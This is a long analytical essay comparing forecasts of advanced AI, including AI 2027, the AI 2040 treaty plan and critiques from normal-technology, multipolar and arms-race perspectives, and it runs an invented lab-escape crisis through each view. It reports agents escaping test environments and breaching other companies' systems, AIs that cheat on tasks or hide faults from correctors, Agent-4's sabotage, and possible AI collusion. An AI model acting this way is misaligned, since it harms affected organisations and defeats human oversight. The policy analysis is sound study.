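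In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) put the burden on those who predict doom. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares that devotes one of its three parts to a story about an invented AI called Sable. They complain that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than superintelligence. When a chatbot behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares count it as evidence of alien drives, and when it behaves well, they reply that it may be pretending. Barnett and colleagues compare this to reasoning that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies might be trying to poison the office.

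We trust the co-worker because we have met many people and know what they usually want. We have known AI agents for only a few years, and in July 2026 some of them broke into another company's servers. Barnett and colleagues could reply that they expected this kind of problem, because they list cheating on assigned tasks among the plausible risks. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made a better objection, arguing that a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness would be dangerous too, so showing that AI's faults are human faults isn't very reassuring.

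The charge of unfalsifiability applies less to *AI 2027* than to the book, because *AI 2027* makes predictions that anyone can check. For example, it predicts that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll.

Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, it is too powerful to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They think engineers will find and correct its faults during that stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is the part of the essay that could support a policy, but the middle stage might last only months, or the systems might learn to hide their faults from the people correcting them.

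### Critiques and short lists

In August 2025 the blogger SE Gyges went through *AI 2027* passage by passage and disputed nearly every important detail, without trying to write a rival scenario. Gyges thought that agents needed far more supervision than any employee, and that nobody could know how hard this would be to fix until someone had fixed it. Gyges also thought that each late or disappointing step would make the later ones much less likely. Gyges saw no important difference between competition with Chinese companies and competition among American ones, and suspected that people told the arms-race story because it was well received in Washington.

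Much of the critique is about motive. Gyges compared *AI 2027* to a pitch for investors in OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year and needed its future models to be enormously profitable. This is a weak argument against Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left. Gyges accepted that Kokotajlo wasn't promoting the company on purpose. A forecast can also be true even if it helps a company raise money.

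Gyges also doubted that OpenAI would pull ahead of its competitors by using its own models for research. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI was doing a growing share of their research. If their figures are roughly accurate, Gyges was right to doubt that one company would pull ahead, but underestimated how useful the models would become.

Some critics commit themselves by publishing a list of predictions, which takes less work than writing a scenario. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, calls the scenario "way off" and gives his own predictions, reasoning that he would otherwise have no right to gloat at Christmas 2027. A list like this can't show how one event leads to another, but readers can check it against what happens. Buterin contributed to a project that combined the two methods by turning his defensive approach into a scenario and posting forecasting questions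 about its milestones on Metaculus.

### A depression, a war and a chip shortage

Yitz (2025), in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, needed only a few days to take up the team's invitation. The post is dated 6 April 2025. Yitz accepts most of the technical assumptions in *AI 2027* and changes the politics:

1. A trade war grows into something that people call a second Great Depression. Investors flee, and most AI companies fail or come close to it.
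2. Late in 2026 China, short of chips, invades Taiwan. Engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own factory so that China can't have it.
3. America and China both start to build replacements, which will take more than four years. Until then neither can train much larger models.
4. In early 2027 DeepCent has a model slightly better than its best researcher. Thousands of copies think so much alike that they are worth only about ten very fast colleagues, and research goes three times as fast.
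5. By the end of 2027 progress has nearly stopped, and campaigners hope to persuade two world leaders to limit chip production until somebody solves alignment.

China shows no restraint in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*. It pools its resources to overtake America and steals American models with little trouble, but a chip shortage caused by its own war holds it back. Yitz puts "optimistic" in quotation marks and doesn't consider this the most likely future. The story is meant only to show that superhuman AI by 2030 isn't inevitable. Yitz therefore criticizes the timetable and fatalism about it, but doesn't dispute the danger.

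The first step soon proved wrong, because investment in AI rose in 2025 and 2026. A trade war would probably have been too small a shock anyway. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that tariffs might raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15–17% or more. The *AI 2027* team replied that the computing power behind the largest model grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, six weeks of growth would make up for a 17% rise in cost. Destroying TSMC's factory would slow AI far more, so nearly all of the delay in Yitz's story depends on the war rather than the tariffs.

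### A hopeful 2035

*AI in 2035*, a blog essay from October 2025, is a real alternative to the doom scenario, and its writer considers imminent superintelligence very unlikely. It makes three assumptions. The first is that there is no fundamental leap towards AGI and agents take another ten years to become generally useful. The second is that developers learn to design "pro-human" AI, which doesn't make people dependent or deluded. The third is that methods borrowed from neuroscience let AI learn continually with 100 to 1,000 times less computing power.

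In one scenario, disappointed investors sell off AI companies between 2025 and 2028, and open models catch up with private ones. From 2027 public agencies start to buy pro-human systems, and "pro-human" becomes a selling point, as "organic" is for food. In the early 2030s AI becomes so cheap to run that schools and local firms have their own, and the owners of huge data centres lose their power.

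The first and third assumptions are hard to reconcile. An AI that keeps learning from experience would be a large advance in itself, because one reason many people think AGI is distant is that current AI can't do this. If training became 1,000 times cheaper, a community centre could train a useful model, but the owner of a giant data centre could train a far more capable one. The essay needs to explain why nobody would do so. It describes states and companies losing interest in the race to AGI after early disappointments, but cheap continual learning is the sort of breakthrough that would revive their interest.

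The scenario hardly mentions China. It lists China among the places where AI power is concentrated, and then the race simply "loses legitimacy". A government that still feared its rival would want to know why the rival had stopped, and the scenario doesn't explain this.

The writer says the essay isn't a prediction and admits to searching for a hopeful story, just as the writer of an action film searches for a catastrophe. The writer produced the first draft by giving the assumptions to four chatbots and questioning their answers, which were impressively coherent. But a chatbot can write a coherent story from almost any premise, so the coherence is little evidence that the future will look like that.

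### Five futures for European officials

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios, each with two endings, for officials who have to plan without knowing which will happen. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits, American investment stalls and Europe benefits from small, cheap models. CFG says the scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it.

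CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, including whether AI can speed up AI research threefold, whether America leads China by less than a year, and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding agreement. Each of the nine is either true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest.

Two of those decisions matter for the critics. CFG ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments in a world where AI can't speed up AI research, because it thought neither government would then care enough. But governments act on what they believe, and the White House was already talking about winning the race in 2025. Critics such as Ó hÉigeartaigh fear a dangerous race for a prize that may not exist. CFG also left out worlds in which powerful open models spread without large-scale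 misuse, because it considered them less useful for planning, not because it considered them unlikely. Buterin hopes for a world much like that, and its exclusion on those grounds isn't evidence against his view.

CFG regards misaligned advanced AI as an existential danger, so its five futures are not a critic's answer to the doom scenario. CFG drew on an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo and exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team. According to *AI Futures Project*, a page that collects passages from Scott Alexander's blog, his grants programme gave $30,000 towards the scenario work after *AI 2027* had been well received in America.

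### A slower path from the *AI 2027* team

In July 2026 the team published an alternative of its own. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is a recommendation. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040, where it would otherwise have come in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as a co-author, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

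1. In the late 2020s several alarming models convince Washington that it has lost control of events and can't safely slow down alone. The President proposes joint regulation to China. China agrees because it has similar fears, and because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.
2. The two governments take control of the chip supply, which is possible because so few companies design or make advanced chips. They also trace the chips already in use, and the team estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
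3. All these chips go to data centres that the other country can inspect. Neither side has to trust the other.
4. Companies go on training models, but only up to a limit on ability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the greatest human minds.
5. Those AIs work on alignment inside sealed data centres, watched by people and by AIs from rival companies. Around 2040, once people are confident in them, aligned AIs receive the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and then develop superintelligence.

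The team doesn't want to wait much longer than that, because treaties weaken over time. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might also build a decisive AI after a little over a decade.

Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that even during the slowdown the economy would roughly double every year. Growth that fast could restart the rivalry between America and China. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow ninefold relative to China's within ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that both countries monitor.

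The scenario is weakest at its start. By design, America makes only good decisions in it, while other countries follow their interests. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it takes for granted the political change the policy needs. He reports that individual team members give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening and see a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan explains how each country would watch the other's computers but not how the two would make decisions together. For example, they would have to agree on when to raise the limit, and each would favour a date that suited its own companies.

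China's reason for signing is also fragile, because a treaty that ends the race in a tie appeals to a country that expects to lose. If American models are only two or three months ahead, as Asia Society estimates, Chinese leaders may expect to catch up without a treaty. If Chinese models are far behind, as Huawei's chairman suggested, those leaders may want to speed up before signing.

There may not be enough time, either. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that is right, inspectors might not be ready in time to enforce even a treaty signed immediately. The group has also started to propose measures that America could take alone, in an August post it lists as "tentative proposals for domestic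 AI regulation".

| Work | Does the writer reject the doom forecast? | What slows AI down | What China does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yitz | Only its timetable | A depression, a war and a chip shortage | Invades Taiwan and keeps racing |
| SE Gyges | Yes | Unreliable agents | Competes much as American companies do |
| *AI in 2035* | Yes | No leap towards AGI | Almost nothing |
| CFG | No | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the scenario |
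| AI Futures Project | No | A treaty with inspections | Signs, because it expects to lose |

Alexander wants people to treat Plan A as the minimum that other proposals should match. He suggests that when a politician proposes to ban data centres or scrap safety rules, voters should ask where that leads and whether the result is as good as Plan A's. This is a fairer demand than the one the team made in 2025, because it is addressed to people who recommend a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a modest policy with a good chance of becoming law may do more good than a much better one with a 3–15% chance. But to make that argument, they would have to say how much good the modest policy would do if AI became as powerful as the team expects.

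### Detail and probability

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely while making it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that America and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

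A scenario can be unlikely as a whole even if each of its steps is likely. As with the five links of *AI 2027*, if five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. With ten such steps, it falls to 11%.

Steps in a real scenario usually affect one another. If a single cause decided all five, they would succeed or fail together, and the whole scenario would have an 80% chance. If exactly one step always failed, and each was equally likely to be the one, each would still have an 80% chance but the scenario would have none. Most scenarios lie between these extremes. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 65%. The right figure for each step is its chance given that the earlier steps have happened. If the five 80% figures were estimated that way, 33%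 is correct.

*AI in 2035* shows how relying on several assumptions at once can weaken a hopeful scenario. Its writer calls the three assumptions "mild" because experts consider each at least likely. If each had a 60% chance and they were independent, all three would hold only 22% of the time. The first assumption makes the third less likely, so the real figure should be lower.

The *AI 2027* team used similar arithmetic in its answer to Yitz. For illustration, it assumed a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. If these are independent, there is a 66% chance of at least one and less than a 3% chance of all three. The team says this is partly why its median date for superhuman AI was later than 2027, even though 2027 was its most likely single year. If one crisis would set off all three, both figures become 30%.

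A critic who says only that something will probably delay AI is thus more likely to be right than one who says what it will be. That is a good reason to keep a forecast general, but it makes the forecast less useful, because a government would prepare differently for a war over Taiwan than for a stock market crash.

A disaster can be likely even if one story of how it happens is not, because other routes can lead to it. If the five-step route to a disaster has a 33% chance, and two other independent routes have a 20% chance each, the chance of disaster by at least one of them is 57%. Critics who only multiply the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* have refuted that story without showing that disaster is unlikely.

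The *AI 2027* team seems to know how fragile the details of its scenario are. Kulveit bet the team $800 against its $100 that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Kulveit has to be about 89% sure of winning for the bet to make sense, and the team's post joked that it was "basically giving money away" to him.

But detail also helps people find mistakes. The researcher Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which is clever enough to know its makers are about to catch it, does nothing while they cut the link between its copies. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be poor at company politics, or that the committee might decide out of its sight, and he acknowledged that the objection might make the slowdown ending less plausible. Dai's question depended on details that would be missing from a general statement that people will switch off a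 dangerous AI in time.

Writing a plan out can expose the same kind of gap. Kokotajlo's team calls this "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare explains as testing a proposal by describing in full how it might work. In an early version of the team's plan, America and China agreed to pause before AI could replace the best programmers. The team then realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist, and had to add a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

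## One crisis run through each model

Most critics haven't written a scenario, but their accounts can be scrutinized in the same way if someone else supplies the events. The following case is invented for that purpose, and none of the writers below has commented on it.

An American laboratory has AI that does most of its AI research unaided, and Chinese laboratories are six months behind. During a test, one of the American laboratory's agents escapes its test environment and seriously damages other organisations' computer systems before engineers stop it. Nobody knows yet whether it was doing its task carelessly or had a lasting goal of its own. The US government has to choose whether to pause the most advanced research, let it continue or negotiate a joint limit with China.

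The escape is close to real events. OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Washington's choice would be hard to predict. President Trump floated further controls on AI after the Hugging Face breach, Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports, but in September he called the industry's warnings a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*. The automated research is still hypothetical. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists their August 2026 essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

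So the case assumes that the first link of *AI 2027* holds and leaves the other four open. That is a little unfair to critics who deny the first link, but a government may have to act even if they turn out to be wrong. Below, "stated" marks a position that supporters of an account have taken in public, usually about something less serious. "Inferred" marks a step that seems to follow from such a position.

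### Normal technology: liability and better control

Narayanan and Kapoor have come closest to answering the case, because their newsletter discussed the Hugging Face breach at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They think known control methods, which limit an AI from outside, would have prevented the breach, but that more capable agents will need better methods.

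In the invented case, they would expect investigators to find that the laboratory had neglected basic precautions (inferred). They would expect the rest of the economy to keep adopting AI slowly, however fast the laboratory's research went (stated). They would want the US government to make the company liable for what its agents do, set standards for how laboratories govern themselves, and invest in control research (stated). They call such standards a way to "pace the frontier", so they might accept a halt at this laboratory until it met the standards, but probably not a general pause (inferred).

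They also have an older objection to how this laboratory works. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warned against "AI organizations", complex groups of agents that a developer runs alongside traditional organisations instead of fitting agents into them. A laboratory whose agents do most of the research sounds very much like one.

Their answer on China is weaker. They wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that hostile states can match the best AI within months (stated). China would therefore soon have similar AI and a similar control problem (inferred). Their argument that accidents stay local is little help, because this agent damaged other organisations, perhaps abroad. They also leave out military AI, so they don't explain what either army would do with the research.

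They say one test of their framework is whether the fierce public reaction to the 2026 incidents meaningfully changes how companies behave (stated). If laboratories had faced liability and followed the new standards for a year, and their agents were still causing more and more damage, that would be strong evidence against the framework (inferred).

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. But they think the incidents support their expectation of continuity, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and attracted attention while still far from causing serious harm. The invented case would weaken that claim, unless milder incidents had come first and the company had ignored them. Noticing such incidents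 can also take a lot of work. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic caught its own models' break-ins only after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

### Balance among many AIs: keep the rivals separate

Buterin would look at who else has capable AI. Other American laboratories and security teams could use their own AI to find and close the security holes the agent had used (inferred). China's AI, six months behind, would continue to limit what the American laboratory could do with its lead (inferred from his view that two competing states are safer than one dominant state).

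The laboratory's nearest rivals may be American. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*, two other American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. If the invented laboratory had such competitors, merging them with it to beat China would remove the closest checks on its AI. By Buterin's reasoning, Washington should therefore keep the companies separate and give defenders early access to the best tools (inferred). He would also welcome a delay but apparently no longer expects one (stated).

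Buterin's account gives an unusual reason to pause only the leading laboratory. If that laboratory stopped for six months, its rivals would catch up and the balance between them would improve (inferred). The Chinese laboratories would catch up too, which Buterin could accept but an American government that wanted to win could not.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Buterin explained how the balance could fail. If every AI grows exponentially, he said, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In the worst case, one discovery lets its finder make all the others before anyone else can respond. A gap that kept widening after the AI took over most of the research would therefore be strong evidence against relying on rivals (stated). So would signs that AIs from competing companies had helped the escaped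 agent or hidden what it was doing (inferred).

### State rivalry: what is a disobedient weapon worth?

People who fear a Chinese victory expect China to act quickly, but they disagree about what America should do. Andreessen's strategy is to build as fast as possible (stated), so he would presumably tell Washington to let the laboratory repair its defences and carry on (inferred). Trump took a similar position in September (stated).

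Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that America can be careful (stated). With a six-month lead, America could take some care, then offer to share the benefits with a China that knew it was losing (inferred). Supporters of deterrence by sabotage expect Beijing to spy on the laboratory and perhaps damage its data centres (stated). They would want Washington to negotiate limits before that happened (inferred).

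The escape matters to this whole group because it affects whether a state can use a lead in AI. A state can't safely threaten its rivals with a weapon that may ignore instructions. Andreessen would have to treat the damage as an ordinary security failure, while Aschenbrenner could treat it as the danger he had warned about. Until investigators know why the agent escaped, anyone who argues for continuing has to guess at the cause.

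Negotiators would have little to build on. In his Hoover Institution paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI. The hotline and the planned talks came later, and neither limits what a laboratory may develop.

Supporters of this account rarely say what would prove them wrong. The idea of a decisive lead would look mistaken if America held its lead for several years, with AI improving itself throughout, and still couldn't force any important concession from Beijing. Deterrence by sabotage would look mistaken if Chinese leaders knew about an American rush to build superintelligence and neither threatened it nor tried to catch up. Both tests are this report's inferences.

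### The misdescribed race: slow every American laboratory

Critics of the race expect knowledge of the new methods to leak and Chinese companies to catch up (stated). China's government would go on promoting practical uses of AI, unless it concluded from American alarm that a race had begun (inferred). On this view, Washington has time to pause. It should impose the same tests on every American laboratory, so that none gains by being careless, and talk to Beijing about the accident (inferred). Arbel and Tokson themselves have asked only for ordinary cost-benefit regulation.

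RAND (2026) provides another argument for this view. It describes national competition as five distinct but related races, including those for AGI, military power and adoption throughout the economy, and says that a country's gains from AI depend on what remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. By that measure, the escape has already reduced the leader's gains, and another like it would reduce them further (inferred).

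But this case challenges the view that the race is a fiction, because the laboratory already has AI that does AI research, which nearly meets one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's two conditions for a decisive advantage. Whether a pause would have only minor drawbacks then depends on whether the leader could hold its lead, and nobody would know that when Washington had to choose.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses a definition from the scholar Wallace that distinguishes arms races from states' normal efforts to improve their forces, and it concludes that AI did not meet it on spending. If American and Chinese military spending on AI began to jump in response to each other, at least the arms race would be real (inferred). A lead that grew from six months to a year despite leaks would be worse for the critics, because their advice assumes that leads fade (inferred).

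### Institutional harm: who let the agent out?

Some experts said OpenAI was wrong to blame the technology for the breach of Hugging Face, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Writers on institutional harm would treat the invented case the same way. They would ask who approved the test, who skipped the precautions and who has to pay for the damage (inferred). They would expect the company to call its agent rogue, then ask for secrecy and public money by claiming that only the company understands the danger (inferred).

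These critics also worry about who advises the President. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and quotes Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed". This is a practical problem in a crisis because the people who know most about the agent work for the company that lost control of it.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that legislatures, other rule-making bodies and civil society should decide how much risk the public accepts. They think technologists have taken over that decision by talking about an arms race and extinction. Congress would therefore set the conditions for restarting the research (inferred), and the company would compensate its victims and open its records (inferred). They do not say clearly whether to pause in the meantime. They say little about China, except that each company uses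 it as an excuse (stated). *Gradual Disempowerment* would add that both governments will feel pressure to hand more work to AI (stated).

This account would be much weaker if the same kind of escape happened at a public laboratory with no investors, strong outside supervision and every known precaution in place (inferred). Better institutions would then not be enough, and doom forecasters could fairly say that the problem was the AI itself.

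### How much is six months worth?

Suppose that AI's capability doubles every four months. A six-month lead is then a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

Suppose also that a country's usable power is its AI's capability multiplied by the share of its economy that uses it. If 20% of the leader's economy uses AI, the follower matches the leader's usable power once about 57% of its own economy uses AI, since 2.83 × 20% ≈ 57%. If the lead were three months, closer to Asia Society's estimate of the real gap, 34% would be enough. If accidents wiped out 30% of the leader's gains and none of the follower's, the follower could match a six-month lead with about 40% adoption.

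This supports the critics of the race, but only in the long run. At the pace the Census Bureau recently measured among American firms, the follower would need more than four years to raise adoption from 20% to 57%, and the leader's adoption would be rising too. If the leader reached 36%, the follower couldn't match it even with 100% adoption.

Multiplying capability by adoption to get national power is an unproven assumption. The four-month figure is also rough. It comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says the length of task that AI can complete doubles about that often, but a model that handles tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as powerful.

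The rule is most misleading for military uses that don't need wide adoption. One hacking unit can use the best model even if the country's hospitals and factories don't. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about criminals. In such cases the leader keeps its full advantage, no matter how widely the follower's economy uses AI.

The result also changes if AI research feeds on itself and the doubling time falls:

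| Capability doubles every | A six-month lead is worth | Adoption the follower needs to match 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 57% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 2 months | 8 times | 160%, which is impossible |

Once the doubling time is below about 2.6 months, adoption alone can't make up for the lead. Buterin worries about this accelerating growth, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on it. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts that extra agents and computing power will bring more waste and repetition, so that progress looks more linear than exponential. The same six months would then matter less each year. The invented case fits either forecast, because a laboratory could automate most of its research and still find that its agents mainly repeated one another's work.

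### The same case in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains a very similar decision, but the lead is two months instead of six, and the evidence is of sabotage inside the company instead of damage outside it. According to the summary on the AI 2027 site, continuing leads to an AI takeover, while slowing down leads to a superintelligence that answers to senior company and government officials. China keeps racing after either choice. *AI 2027* states all of these details.

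Six months is a much better position because, even without China's consent, it would allow a longer slowdown than the team thought politically realistic. Public damage would also give a President evidence to show Congress and Beijing. The plan Axios described in July 2026 recommends a deal among all the major powers, in which companies in several countries scale up slowly. Its supporters would therefore want Washington to negotiate (inferred).

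If investigators could read the agent's reasoning, found no hidden goal and corrected the fault in its successors, that would count against the third link of the scenario, in which the systems are misaligned and hide it (inferred). An investigation that found nothing would be harder to interpret, because *AI 2027* predicts that a sufficiently capable system will look innocent.

### Which accounts fit together?

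In the first week, nearly everyone could agree to isolate the laboratory's agents, preserve the records and fix the flaws the agent had used. The main dispute starts when the laboratory asks to resume its research and China has used the delay to catch up.

The normal technology view combines easily with the case against the race. Both draw on Ding's work on how technologies spread, and both put domestic regulation ahead of racing to build the best model. The institutional harm view is compatible with them on liability and concentrated power, but not on everything. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their emphasis roughly matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, except that she relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about "the current path of capitalism" and doubt that it threatens human survival. Watters would share the worry about companies but reject the word "normal".

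Buterin's defences fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience approach, but open models are a difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting open models because these spread power, though they concede that doing so could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes. If a laboratory had automated most of its research, that might be such a change, and governments would then have to reverse the policy in the middle of the crisis.

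The state rivalry account contradicts two of the others. A government can't seek American dominance and also rely on a Chinese rival to keep American AI in check. It also can't believe both that six months will decide the world order and that a six-month pause would do little harm. *AI 2027*, by contrast, depends on state rivalry for its fourth link.

The conflict between *AI 2027* and normal technology is harder to settle by compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a guide that a middle ground is hard to find because defending against a superintelligence means concentrating control over AI, while defending against people who misuse AI often means spreading that control. The AI Futures Project expects that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about its limits irrelevant. Still, both sides can support audits,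 better control methods and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would be useful in the invented case.

### Scores on the five tests

In the table, 2 means a clear answer, 1 a partial answer and 0 almost no answer. The scores are judgements of how complete each account is, and a clear answer can still be false. *AI 2027* scores highest partly because detailed accounts do better on these tests, and a scenario with dated events is detailed by design.

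| Account | How capable does AI become? | What leads to what? | What do rival states do, and why? | What goes wrong? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | 2: far more capable than today, but people keep control | 2: each stage between invention and use slows the effects | 1: explains civilian accidents but leaves out the military | 2: accidents, misuse and inequality | 1: companies' response is a test, but the core thesis is hard to refute |
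| Balance among many AIs | 2: superhuman, at least for the sake of argument | 1: defences stop a takeover, if they are ready in time | 1: states check each other but also have reasons to weaken defences | 2: plagues, hacking and manipulation | 1: a widening lead would count against Buterin, but some supporters put the risk at zero |
| State rivalry | 1: an obedient tool for Andreessen, superintelligence for Aschenbrenner | 1: only Aschenbrenner explains how a small lead becomes decisive | 2: each state fears the other's victory and acts on that fear | 2: authoritarian rule or war | 0: supporters don't say what a harmless Chinese lead would look like |
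| Misdescribed race | 1: supporters disagree | 2: ideas leak, rivals catch up and leads fade | 1: a dash gains little, unless AI research feeds on itself | 2: racing weakens safeguards and can start a real race | 2: linked jumps in military spending, or a lead that keeps growing |
| Institutional harm | 1: today's AI for some writers, AI that replaces most workers for others | 2: owners gain power as other people lose the means to resist | 1: explains the talk about China but offers little policy towards it | 2: exploitation, collapse or a gradual loss of influence | 1: labour's share of income is one measure, but Kasirzadeh sets no thresholds |
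| *AI 2027* | 2: superintelligence, with dates | 2: five links that a critic can deny one by one | 2: neither state trusts the other enough to stop | 2: extinction, or rule by a small committee | 1: early milestones can fail, but the race ending looks peaceful until late |
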